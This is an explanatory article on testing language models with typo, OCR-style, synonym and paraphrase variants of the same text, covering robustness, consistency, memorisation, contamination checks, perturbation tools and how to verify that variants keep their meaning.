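# Testing language models with paraphrased and corrupted copies of the same text

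## What the test is and the three questions it can ask

A large language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, to predict how a text continues. To test one, a researcher can take a text, make copies with typing errors, scanning errors, swapped words or completely new phrasing, and compare what the model does with each copy. Researchers use the comparison to find out whether the model handles messy input, whether it gives the same answer to the same content, and whether it has stored the exact wording of something in its training data.

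The tester starts with a source passage and makes altered copies of it, called variants. The rule that produces a variant, such as "swap two neighbouring letters", is called a perturbation. The tester keeps the model, its settings, the instructions, and the task the same. The task may be to answer a question about the passage, translate it, or predict it word by word. Since only the wording differs, any difference in output beyond what a repeat run would show must come from the wording. Explaining why the wording affects the output is harder, and most of the disagreement in this field is about that.

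### The bridge at Harlow

In this example, the source passage is an invented sentence: "The bridge at Harlow opened in May 1907 and was closed to carts in 1931." The tester gives it to a model and asks when the bridge opened. Five variants of the passage follow. The scanning error imitates a mistake by optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns an image of a page into text and sometimes misreads one letter as another.

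| Variant | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | The bridge at Harlow opneed in May 1907 and was closed to carts in 1931. | "e" and "n" trade places |
| OCR error | Tbe bridge at Harlow opened in May 1907 and was dosed to carts in 1931. | "h" becomes "b", "cl" becomes "d" |
| Synonym | The bridge at Harlow opened in May 1907 and was shut to carts in 1931. | "shut" for "closed" |
| Full paraphrase | Harlow's bridge came into use in May 1907, and from 1931 carts were no longer allowed on it. | New wording throughout |
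| Faulty variant | The bridge at Harlow opened in May 1901 and was closed to carts in 1931. | 1907 becomes 1901 |

Four of these leave the answer at 1907. The faulty variant changes it, so a model that answers from the given text should now output 1901. A program that rewrites the text can produce such variants by accident, but a tester may also include one deliberately.

Edit distance is the usual measure of how far a variant is from its source. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The typo "opneed" differs from "opened" in its third and fourth letters, so correcting it takes two substitutions and the distance is 2, even though the typist made a single slip. The faulty variant has a distance of 1 because it changes only one character (7 to 1), which makes it the closest to the source even though it is the only variant with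 a different answer.

Edit distance can also count words or tokens. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a piece of a word. Replacing "closed" with "shut" takes six character edits but only one word edit, so the distance depends on the unit. Tokens also affect how the model processes a misspelling, since a common word like "opened" is often one token but tends to break into several when misspelled.

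A second measure looks at shared runs of words. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, wanted to find repeated text in the huge collections that developers train models on. They treated each document as the set of all its five-word sequences and estimated the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of sequences the two sets share divided by the number of different sequences in both sets together:

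$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Harlow sentence has fifteen words and therefore eleven five-word sequences. Changing 1907 spoils five of them and leaves six. Source and faulty variant together contain sixteen different sequences, so the similarity is 6/16, or 0.375. The typo and the synonym also come out at exactly 0.375, because each of them spoils five sequences as well. The full paraphrase scores 0. By this measure a tester could not tell the wrong date from the harmless synonym, and would rank the perfectly good paraphrase below both. (The low numbers are partly an effect of length. In a document of a thousand words, one changed word hardly registers.)

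A near-duplicate is a text that shares most of its wording with another without being identical to it. Lee and colleagues accepted a pair of documents as duplicates if the sequence comparison flagged them and their edit similarity was above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Near-duplicates can state different facts. For example, two web pages in the study advertise flights in the same sentences, but one is for flights from Halifax to Basel and the other for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Near-duplicates also occur naturally in large numbers. Many of the pairs found in news collections were the same article published on several sites. A text and its naturally occurring near-duplicates make up a near-duplicate family.

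A semantic duplicate has the same content as another text but shares little of its wording, like the full paraphrase of the Harlow sentence. For programming and logic problems, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter, functional definition, under which a training example duplicates a test problem if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the problem.

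### What each question predicts

Robustness is the ability to withstand noise. The tester gives the model the typo and the OCR error, and a robust model still answers 1907. This test only makes sense if the answer can still be recovered from the noisy text. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a perturbation as meaning-preserving when it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information the model needs to reach it. By that standard, "dosed to carts" is harmless when the question is about the opening date, but it would be less clearly harmless if the question were about what happened in 1931.

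Consistency is whether a model gives the same answer when the text is reworded, so again an unchanged answer is the good result. The answer doesn't have to be correct. A model that wrongly answers 1931 to the source passage and to every rewording of it is still perfectly consistent. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of 13 models on paraphrases of items from four sets of factual and mathematical questions. They switched off random sampling so that random variation in the answers would not be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

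With memorisation the expectation turns round, because here the evidence is a difference. A model that has stored the Harlow sentence should do better on the original wording than on the variants. "Better" can mean more right answers. It can also mean a lower loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a text. For a text of n tokens,

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

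If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and at one tenth it is 2.30. When the model has memorized a text, the probabilities approach 1 and the loss approaches 0. The tester can compare the loss on the source passage with the loss on the variants without asking the model any questions about the bridge.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) also predicts that performance on memorised text should drop sharply under even slight corruption, such as flipping 2 percent of the bits, while performance on text the model understands but has not memorised should decline gradually as the corruption grows. It illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose performance drops abruptly on a Shakespeare poem but declines slowly on a BBC text too recent to have been in its training data. The comparison clarifies the hypothesis more than it supports it, because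 a famous poem and a news text differ in many ways besides whether the model has seen them.

If the corrupted copy gives 1901 as the year the bridge opened and the model still answers 1907, the answer cannot have come from that copy. *LastingBench* (2025) describes a related experiment that left the passages alone and rewrote each question to contradict the original. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave the old answer to 40 percent of the contradictory questions, although it could reply that it did not know. Memory would explain this result, but careless reading of the new questions would also explain some of it.

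### Contamination and membership inference

Memorisation matters especially when the source passage is a test item. A model's training data is contaminated when it contains test items, or near or semantic duplicates of them. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) points out that contamination inflates scores and so leads people to choose the wrong model. Contamination is also hard to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard filters over semantic duplicates they had found in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of them. The problem persists. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports base models (models that have had only their initial training on raw text) that reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not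 in their input.

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to work from the model's behaviour. Membership inference is a test that uses a model's outputs to judge whether a given text was in its training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, which takes the model's raw loss on the text and assumes that the loss is lower for texts the model has seen. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. To account for this, testers can compare the loss with a second model's loss on the same text, or with the first model's average loss on slightly altered copies.

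Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) give a clear example in *Mosaic Memory*, because they controlled what the model had seen. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens each, inserted each one into a book, and further trained a small model, CroissantLLM, on the books. They kept another 100 sequences out of the training data. For every sequence, they divided the small model's loss by the loss of a reference model. A low ratio suggests that the small model predicts the sequence better than expected, and so was probably trained on it.

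To turn such ratios into a verdict, the tester needs a cut-off. A stricter cut-off raises fewer false alarms but misses more members. The ROC curve plots the share of members caught against the share of non-members wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. The usual score for membership inference is the area under this curve, the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.90 when Shilov and colleagues inserted a sequence ten times verbatim, and 0.59 when they inserted it once.

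### From noisy translation to large language models

Noise tests are older than today's general-purpose models. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested translation systems on text corrupted by swapping neighbouring letters, scrambling the letters within whole words, replacing letters with adjacent keys on the keyboard, or inserting real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. One German-to-English system, Nematus, fell from 34.2 to 3.4 with one swap in every word of four or more letters, and to 10.7 with the real mistakes. A German speaker had no difficulty translating a scrambled text that the systems failed to translate. This noise was much heavier than the Harlow typo, which affects one word in fifteen.

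*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method called CheckList, modelled on how engineers test software without looking at its code. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and counts how often it does. In a directional test, the change should move the output in a known way. The Harlow typo belongs to an invariance test, and the 1901 variant to a directional one. Both tests compare one output with another, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand. Swapping two adjacent letters in a question changed 11.6 percent of the answers from a reading-comprehension system that did very well on its standard benchmark. In one case, changing "duty" to "udty" changed the system's answer from 7 million to 5 million.

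Because a single large language model can handle many tasks from written instructions, testers began to perturb whole benchmarks, including the instructions. Romanou and colleagues compare their work with eleven earlier studies and tools, eight of them from 2024. Meanwhile, a separate line of research examined training data, which developers were collecting from the web, where the tests also appear. Lee and colleagues recount that GPT-2's developers searched for overlaps with test sets after training, while GPT-3's developers tried to filter them out beforehand. They also describe a study of C4, a widely used web collection, which found that it contained verbatim copies of up to 14.4 percent of the test examples for various standard tasks.

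### One gap, two readings

These two lines of research run much the same experiment, in which a model is scored on the original questions and on reworded ones, and the scores are compared. Romanou and colleagues treat a drop as brittleness, while Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, treat it as a sign of memorisation. In their test of six models on 100 multiple-choice questions, average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent on the original wording to 56.4 percent on paraphrases, and they comment that "a purely reasoning-based model would show zero drop". Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found a drop in two smaller models and attributed it to "residual memorization/brittleness", which reflects the difficulty of telling the two apart.

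The claim about zero drop is too strong. Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems lost most of their score on corrupted versions of held-out test sentences, which they could not have memorized. Unfamiliar or damaged wording can therefore lower a model's score even without memorization. In Reddy M and Karmakar's data, two of the six models scored higher on the paraphrases. One of them was GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases and gained 8.9 points.

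Faghih and colleagues also found, on a larger scale, that rewording questions changes answers in both directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3 percent correctly in the original wording. When they took its majority answer across the different wordings of each question, 5.8 percent of its right answers became wrong and 13.5 percent of its other answers became right. The loss of about 4.4 points and gain of about 3.2 left a net drop of only 1.2. Memorised wording could explain the losses but not the gains. They reasonably conclude that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, but the figures do not rule it out for some of the questions. A model may have memorised a few items and be unsteady on the rest.

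If a model answers 1907 to the original Harlow sentence and something else to the paraphrase, a tester cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is memorization or fragility. The Harlow sentence is made up, so a model that has never seen it cannot have memorized it, and the gap must come from fragility. But a model may have seen a public benchmark question in training, so a gap there could have either cause.

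## Making the variants

The drop in a model's scores from source passages to variants depends partly on how the tester made the variants, and the settings matter as much as the kind of change. For example, two studies may both report results "at 10 percent noise" even though one damaged three times as many words as the other.

### Typos

Typing errors come in four basic kinds. The typist presses a wrong key (substitution), presses an extra one (insertion), misses one (deletion), or presses two in the wrong order (transposition). The simplest generator makes one of these errors at a random place and picks any new letter at random from the alphabet. It may turn "bridge" into "brqdge", which few people would type because q and i are far apart on the keyboard.

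A keyboard-neighbour model only allows wrong keys that lie next to the right one. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics conference, 2026) builds on this idea with MulTypo, a typo generator that covers twelve languages and uses the keyboard layout of each.

| Typo | Rule in MulTypo | "bridge" becomes |
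|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The key directly to the left or right, in the same row | bridhe |
| Insertion | An extra neighbouring key after the right one | bridghe |
| Deletion | One letter goes missing | brige |
| Transposition | Two adjacent letters swap, if different hands type them | brdige |

The tester chooses a typo rate between 0 and 1. MulTypo multiplies the rate by the number of words and rounds the result, so a rate of 0.1 gives the fifteen-word Harlow sentence two typos. It then draws a word for each typo, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length |w|:

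$$P(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v}\sqrt{|v|}}$$

MulTypo skips digits and number words such as "three" or "hundred", which leaves 1907 and 1931 intact. Among the other thirteen words, "bridge" has a 10 percent chance of getting the first typo and "at" has a 6 percent chance. (Taken literally, the rule also spares "money" and "freight", since it skips any word that contains a number word.)

MulTypo next chooses a position within the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, because people rarely get it wrong. The second letter has a weight of 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between. In "opened", the "o" is never chosen, while the "p" has a 13 percent chance and the final "d" 27 percent. MulTypo then picks the kind of typo at random: an insertion 15.25 percent of the time, and each of the other three 28.25 percent of the time. After every typo, it halves the word's weight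 to spread the errors out. It also rejects any edit that would undo an earlier one.

MulTypo swaps two neighboring letters only if different hands type them, because transpositions arise when one hand gets ahead of the other. On an English keyboard, it can turn "opened" into "opneed", since the left hand types "e" and the right hand types "n", but not into "poened", since the right hand types both "o" and "p". It can also swap a letter with the space after it, as in "opene din May".

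Zhao and colleagues tested whether the results look human. At least fifteen people per language each saw 30 damaged sentences, half from MulTypo and half from a generator without the keyboard rules. English raters found an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. In Arabic the simpler generator did slightly better (6.6 against 6.0), but the difference was not significant. Two thirds of the sentences had typo rates of 40 or 70 percent, which hardly anyone reaches in practice. This may explain why English raters found a third of the MulTypo sentences unnatural. MulTypo does not handle Chinese, which people usually type by phonetic spelling, and it does not model phone keyboards or autocorrect.

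MulTypo favours long words, but short words are so common that they still get many of the errors. In the Harlow sentence, the eight short words that are not numbers together get 51 percent of the probability. MulTypo's assumption therefore need not conflict with a finding that *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (2023) cites, that 63 percent of human misspellings occur in words of four letters or fewer, compared with 42.1 percent of OCR errors.

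A tester can also copy real mistakes instead of simulating them. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with WikiTypos, a collection of wrong and corrected words from Wikipedia's edit history. Some of the edits replaced a word with one that means something else, so the collection contains more than typos.

### What the corruption rate counts

MulTypo's rate is the number of typos per word. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, changed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the words in each question. Romanou and colleagues used a default probability of 0.5 for each word and 0.5 for each character, which together should affect about a quarter of all characters. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, made either 4 or 16 edits to each prompt, whatever its length.

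Work on scanned text mostly uses the character error rate (CER), which is the edit distance in characters divided by the length of the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words. Both can exceed 1 because the number of insertions is unlimited.

The Harlow sentence has 15 words and 72 characters, including spaces. The settings affect it as follows:

| Setting | What it counts | Damage to the Harlow sentence |
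|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, rate 0.1 | Typos per word | 2 typos |
| Kodavali and Singh, 10 percent | Words changed | 1 or 2 words |
| CER of 0.1 | Character edits | About 7 edits, in about 5 words |
| Romanou and colleagues, default | Words, then characters within them | 7 or 8 words, many of them badly damaged |
| Ayadi and colleagues, intensity 4 | Edits per prompt | 4 edits |

A CER of 0.1 damages far more than a tenth of the words because every letter is another chance for an error. If each character has a probability c of being wrong, independently of the rest, a word of k letters contains at least one error with probability

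$$1 - (1 - c)^k$$

If each character is changed independently with probability c = 0.1, a two-letter word has a 19 percent chance of containing at least one change, and a six-letter word has a 47 percent chance. Longer words are therefore corrupted more often. If each text instead gets a fixed number of edits, the effect shrinks as texts get longer. Four edits are a lot for a short question but change only about 1 percent of the words in a 300-word passage.

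Some studies count errors in tokens. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) damages the text of novels by adding, deleting or replacing whole tokens, and sets the number of errors as a fraction of the text's length. This unit is awkward for language models because each model divides text into tokens differently, so the same variant can have a different error rate for each model. It is safer to measure the finished variants and report both the CER and the share of words changed. A transposition counts as two edits in the CER but as one typo in MulTypo, so the CER and MulTypo's typo rate will not match even for the same text.

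### Scanning errors

OCR software confuses characters that look alike, reading "rn" as "m", "cl" as "d", or the letter O as a zero. The three main ways to put such errors into a test differ in how much of a real scan they reproduce.

The easiest way to imitate the errors of optical character recognition (OCR) is to use a confusion table, which records how often the software turns each character into each other character. *Noisy Parallel Data Alignment* (2023) builds one by lining up OCR output with its corrected version and counting the edits between them. Substitutions and deletions are usually more common than insertions. A program can then use the table to add the same errors to any clean text at the same frequencies.

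*Scrambled text* (Bourne, 2024) provides a Python library for corrupting text, scrambledtext, which Bourne trained on three collections of old newspapers. His model may keep a character, delete it, replace it with another, or insert extra characters after it. The tester chooses a target character error rate (CER), and the library sets every character's probability of being kept to 1 minus that target and rescales the other probabilities to fit. At a CER of 0.1 his sample sentence is still easy to read, with errors such as "mot aptly" for "most aptly", but at 0.5 it is close to gibberish. Because the process is random, the actual CER can differ from the target. One text with a target of 0.50 had a CER of 0.62.

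When all characters have the same chance of survival, the library still reproduces what a damaged "h" tends to turn into, but it loses the information that "h" goes wrong more often than, say, "x". *Advancing Post-OCR Correction* (2024) avoids this by multiplying all the measured error probabilities by the same factor. If the original scans had a CER of p, doubling every probability gives an expected CER of 2p and keeps the relative error rates of the characters the same.

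Bourne's model also treats every character independently, so it can turn "rn" into "m" only if it deletes the "r" and separately changes the "n" into an "m". It also scatters errors evenly, whereas a stain on a real page ruins several neighbouring words and leaves the rest clean. scrambledtext partly corrects this by letting the tester set the WER along with the CER. With a CER of 0.1 and a WER of 0.2, the errors fall in a fifth of the words, and roughly half the characters in those words are wrong.

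A more realistic method is to turn the text into an image of a page, degrade the image, and run real OCR software on it. *Lights, Camera, Action! A Framework to Improve NLP Accuracy over OCR documents* (2021) introduces Genalog, a Python package that does this and then aligns the output with the original. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) gives a full recipe for making noisy Hindi and Marathi sentences. Its program draws each sentence in a 32-point font on a white canvas, applies one random kind of wear, such as ink showing through from the other side, and reads the result with the OCR program Tesseract 5. Before the OCR step, it draws the clean text again on top of the worn image, so the letters stay sharper than on a bad photocopy.

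*GlotOCR Bench* (2026), a test of OCR systems themselves, also uses settings that damage the letters. It tilts the page by up to 2 degrees, warps it by up to 8 pixels, adds random noise, thickens about a quarter of the letters, and changes the spacing between letters. Moving letters closer together can make "rn" look like "m". A warp or a smudge affects neighbouring letters together, so the errors can cluster as they do in real scans. However, the tester can't set an exact error rate and has to adjust the damage, run the OCR and measure the resulting errors. Bourne considers the method too expensive and too difficult for small projects, mainly because it has to generate suitable page layouts.

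Layout can also cause errors. Suppose the Harlow sentence is in a newspaper column next to a fishmonger's advertisement, and the software reads straight across both: "The bridge at Harlow Fresh eels daily opened in May 1907 from J. Webb". Every letter is correct, but the two texts are mixed together. A confusion table never produces this error, and a rendered page produces it only if the page has columns. Genalog's experiments used a plain block of text. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, distinguishes "semantic noise", which is errors in the recognised content, from "formatting noise", which is inconsistent markup. It makes three levels of each, and creates the formatting noise with rules that add, remove or convert markup.

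Real scans paired with a corrected version contain all of these errors at once. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) uses English, French and German texts from a 2019 competition in OCR correction, whose organisers had supplied both versions. The pairs needed cleaning because 1,086 of the 2,800 files labelled French were in Latin and the corrected texts contained alignment symbols. The English texts yielded only 875 questions, so the team added 10,000 from a collection of American newspapers.

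One German passage in the set has "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor) and "undvon" for "und von". Errors at word boundaries, like the second, seem to be common. The average French paragraph has 298 words in the corrected version and 336 in the raw one, while the average German paragraph has 213 in the corrected version and 193 in the raw one. This is probably because the software split words in the French texts and joined them in the German ones.

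With real scans, however, the tester can't choose the error rate or the passage, and there is no scan of the Harlow sentence. Old texts may also have been in the model's training data. Bourne avoided a correction dataset drawn from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books, because a model that has memorised a book can seem very good at repairing it. Error rates in real scans also correlate with other features of the document. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), which studies software that reads handwriting on Greek papyri, points out that the papyri with the most errors are also the damaged, cursive and short ones, so a low score on them might have nothing to do with the errors.

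That study has a good solution that would also work for printed text. For each papyrus, it counts the edits that separate the software's real output from the scholarly edition. It then makes five "synthetic twins" by scattering the same number of edits over the clean text, with different random choices for each twin. All versions have the same text, length and number of errors, so if a system scores differently on the real output and the twins, the reason must be the kind of errors and where they fall.

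Some evidence suggests that realistic noise matters, although it comes from training OCR correctors, not from testing language models. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) trained the same model with two kinds of noise and kept everything else fixed. The model trained on noise based on lookalike letters from different alphabets removed 15.1 percent of the errors in the study's "Gold" test set. The model trained on random noise, which did not match the real equipment, made the text 7.1 percent worse.

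### Replacing words

The simplest source of substitute words is a list of synonyms, usually WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. WordNet lists "shut" as a synonym for "closed", which gives the synonym variant of the Harlow sentence. But most words have several senses, and a program that ignores this may take "bridge" in the dental sense and write "The bridgework at Harlow opened in May 1907". A better program first works out the sense from the context.

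A masked language model has learned to fill in blanks. The tester hides a word, as in "was ___ to carts", and the model ranks the words that could go there. The program then picks one of the k most probable, often at random. A small k gives safe and repetitive choices, and a larger k gives more variety and more odd results. The replacements fit their context better than those from a synonym list, but they need not be close in meaning to the word they replace. "Open" fits the blank as well as "shut" but reverses the meaning. Ayadi and colleagues used a masked model called RoBERTa only to add words, turning "the capital of France" into "the capital city of France". This alters the text less, since all the original words remain.

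Replacing words at random does not preserve the meaning. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers* draws replacements according to how often each word occurs in the novel, so very common words come up most, and the example sentence might say that the Harlow bridge "was the to carts in 1931". Such a variant can't test consistency, but it works as a control because it changes as many words as a synonym variant does. If a model does equally badly on both, it has not benefited from the meaning that the synonyms preserve.

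### Rewriting the whole passage

Most testers now ask a language model for paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write three kinds. A lexical paraphrase changes the vocabulary and keeps the structure, as in "The crossing at Harlow entered service in May 1907 and was shut to wagons in 1931." A syntactic paraphrase keeps the vocabulary and changes the structure, as in "In May 1907 the bridge at Harlow opened, and in 1931 it was closed to carts." A rule-free paraphrase may change anything. Separate instructions for each kind let the tester see whether new words or new sentence structures cause the change in output.

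Paraphrases carry traits of the model that wrote them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing model may make questions easier by standardising the language, or that models may do better on text written by models. It is therefore wise to avoid testing a model on paraphrases it wrote, and to have at least two different models write them.

Round-trip translation sends the passage into another language and back. After a round trip through German, the Harlow sentence might read "The bridge in Harlow opened in May 1907 and closed to wagons in 1931." The tester doesn't have to specify the kind of rewording, and can reword the passage more heavily by choosing a more distant language. However, mistakes in either translation end up in the variant. Ayadi and colleagues use "translation" for a different perturbation, which puts single words into another language and leaves them there to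 imitate people who mix languages.

Free rewriting gives no control over how much of the text changes. One paraphrase may keep half the original words and the next almost none. To compare models across passages, or to make a harmless rewording of a particular size as a control, the tester can limit the rewriting to a set fraction of tokens. The program marks a fifth of them, for example, lets a model replace only those, and rejects any result that differs from the source anywhere else. If we treat each word as a token for simplicity, a fifth of the Harlow sentence is three words, which allows "The bridge at Harlow opened in May 1907 and was shut to wagons from 1931." Raising the fraction step by step produces variants that range from nearly identical to almost entirely new. The text can become stilted, though, and the method cannot replace a syntactic paraphrase because the word order hardly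 changes.

### Choosing the settings

A variant should normally contain only one type of perturbation. If it has both typos and new wording, the tester can't tell which changed the answer. Kodavali and Singh applied typos, doubled letters and dropped letters separately, each at three rates, which gave them nine versions of every benchmark. Real messages often contain several problems, so it is reasonable to test combinations too, but only once the separate effects are known.

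It is better to corrupt the text at several rates than at just one. Zhao and colleagues used 10, 40 and 70 percent. The lowest rates resemble what people type, and the highest show where a model breaks down. A rate of zero belongs in the series too, because it shows what the model does with the unchanged text. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026), a study of programs that decide which of several models should answer a question, uses a similar series of different kinds of change. Its five steps are character errors, synonyms, new syntax, full paraphrase, and "rambling", which adds irrelevant text. They are ordered by distance in meaning, not by difficulty for the model, so a text with typos in every other word could well be harder than a clean paraphrase.

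Random choices need a fixed seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. With the same seed and software, the program makes the same choices again, so others can recreate the variants. But a single variant depends heavily on luck. At a typo rate of 0.1, the Harlow sentence might get its two typos in "at" and "to", or in "bridge" and "opened". Making several variants of each passage, each with its own recorded seed, shows how much these random choices affect the result. The papyrus study's five twins are a sensible minimum.

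Some parts of a text need protection because a small change can alter their meaning. A changed digit can change the answer, as 1901 does in the faulty variant, and a changed letter can turn Harlow into Barlow. Romanou and colleagues protect equations, and Kodavali and Singh damage the questions but not the answer options. Zhao and colleagues put typos into the test items but never into the instructions, so that the model always gets a clear description of its task. Program code also needs protection, since one missing character can stop it from running.

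Protection makes the noise less realistic, as Zhao and colleagues admit. Scanners misread digits too, so a tester studying how a model handles a real archive should allow digits to be corrupted and change the expected answers where necessary. For most other purposes, protection is the better choice. The tester should state which parts were protected, because a passage full of names and dates may have little text left to corrupt. With or without protection, the tester needs to check separately that the finished variants still mean the same thing.

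### A shared library of perturbations

Most research teams have written their own code to make these variants, and "typos" may mean different edits in different studies. Tran's *perturber* (2026), an open-source project from IBM Research, offers a common set of definitions. The software only changes text and doesn't run the model being tested or compute scores, so researchers can use it with their existing testing systems.

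Its catalogue has 68 perturbations in eleven families. The word-level family includes typos, synonyms from WordNet, missing apostrophes, British spellings, split and merged words, and confusable words such as "their" and "there". Other families change characters (capitals, accents, lookalike letters), layout (line breaks, tabs, list markers), or conventions such as date formats and quotation marks. The catalogue also has nine kinds of paraphrase, including lexical, syntactic and round-trip. One entry returns the text unchanged, as a reference.

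"Typos" has two meanings even within this catalogue. `typos` makes character-level errors in words, while `realistic_typos` imitates how people mistype, with keyboard slips, common misspellings, doubled letters and missing spaces. Each has a fixed name, so researchers can report which one they used. Nothing in the word and character families simulates scanning errors. The closest entry replaces letters with similar-looking digits, such as 0 for o, so testers need other tools for OCR noise.

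Each call applies one perturbation. The user supplies the text, the name of the perturbation, its settings and a seed, and gets the changed text back. To combine perturbations, the user feeds the output of one call into the next. This makes the order explicit, which is useful because the order affects the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld".

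For perturbations that follow fixed rules, the output depends only on those four inputs. The program resets its random-number generator before each call and uses seed 0 if the user gives none. Tran ran each of these perturbations 20 times with five different seeds and always got identical output for the same seed. He also found no difference between using the software as a Python library and using it over a network in 378 comparisons.

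The tests covered 63 rule-based perturbations and left out 16 that call a language model. The total is 79 rather than 68, apparently because it includes one entry that IBM withholds for licensing reasons and ten optional ones that run the original code of Romanou and colleagues. The optional entries let a team repeat that study's exact perturbations. Tran also wrote a version of each, so users can compare the two.

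The guarantee of identical output does not cover the 16 that call a language model, which include all the paraphrases. Repeating a request can change the wording, and switching the model behind the service certainly will. A team that wants others to repeat its paraphrase tests has to publish the paraphrases themselves.

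## Checking that the variants still mean the same

Suppose a variant gives 1901 instead of 1907 as the year the Harlow bridge opened, and the tester doesn't notice. If the model reads the passage correctly and answers 1901, the scoring program will mark that answer wrong, and the tester will report a weakness the model doesn't have. If the model instead ignores the passage and answers 1907 from memory, it will look robust. In a memorisation test, faulty variants lower the score on the reworded text, which makes the model seem to depend on the original wording.

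Even a few faulty variants can distort the result, because most answers don't change. Suppose a model's answer changes on 60 of 1,000 passages, and 20 of those changes are correct because the variant's meaning changed. If those 20 are the only faulty variants, they make up 2 percent of all variants but account for a third of the changed answers.

### What "the same" can mean

Testers use two standards. Under the answer standard, a variant passes if the expected answer is unchanged and a reader can still work it out. Under the message standard, it passes only if the whole text still means the same. Romanou and colleagues used the answer standard to check the variants in Brittlebench, while Tran used the message standard for perturber. The two can give different verdicts on the same variant:

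| Change to the Harlow sentence | Question | Answer standard | Message standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 becomes 1913 | When did the bridge open? | Pass | Fail |
| "This matters a great deal to me!" comes first | When did the bridge open? | Pass | Doubtful |
| "closed" becomes "shut" | Does the passage contain the word "closed"? | Fail | Pass |
| 1907 becomes 1901 | When did the bridge open? | Fail | Fail |

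Researchers disagree about the second row. Romanou and colleagues count added emotional phrases and personas as meaning-preserving, but Tran's checks often classed such additions as changing the message, which he considers reasonable. The third row applies to tasks that depend on the wording itself. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

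The answer standard is usually right for a test that asks questions, since the score depends only on the answer. But a variant that passes is approved only for the question it was checked against. The variant with 1913, for example, can be used to ask about the opening but not about the carts. A comparison of losses involves no question, so the tester has to use the message standard.

### Early evidence from word substitution

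Much of the early evidence comes from research on adversarial attacks. An attack program swaps words in a text, such as a film review, until a classifier's output changes, for example from positive to negative. The new words are supposed to be synonyms, so that the text still means the same to a person.

Morris and colleagues tested two such programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were. That is a poor question because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if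 their meanings differ, as with the sentences containing 1907 and 1901.

A stricter version of TextFooler added a grammar checker and raised the minimum similarity scores for swapped words and whole sentences, with thresholds based on human ratings. The average ratings rose to about 4, and the share of successful attacks fell from 85–95 percent to 5–15 percent, depending on the dataset. Most of the apparent fragility therefore depended on loose checking, although strict thresholds probably also block some good synonyms.

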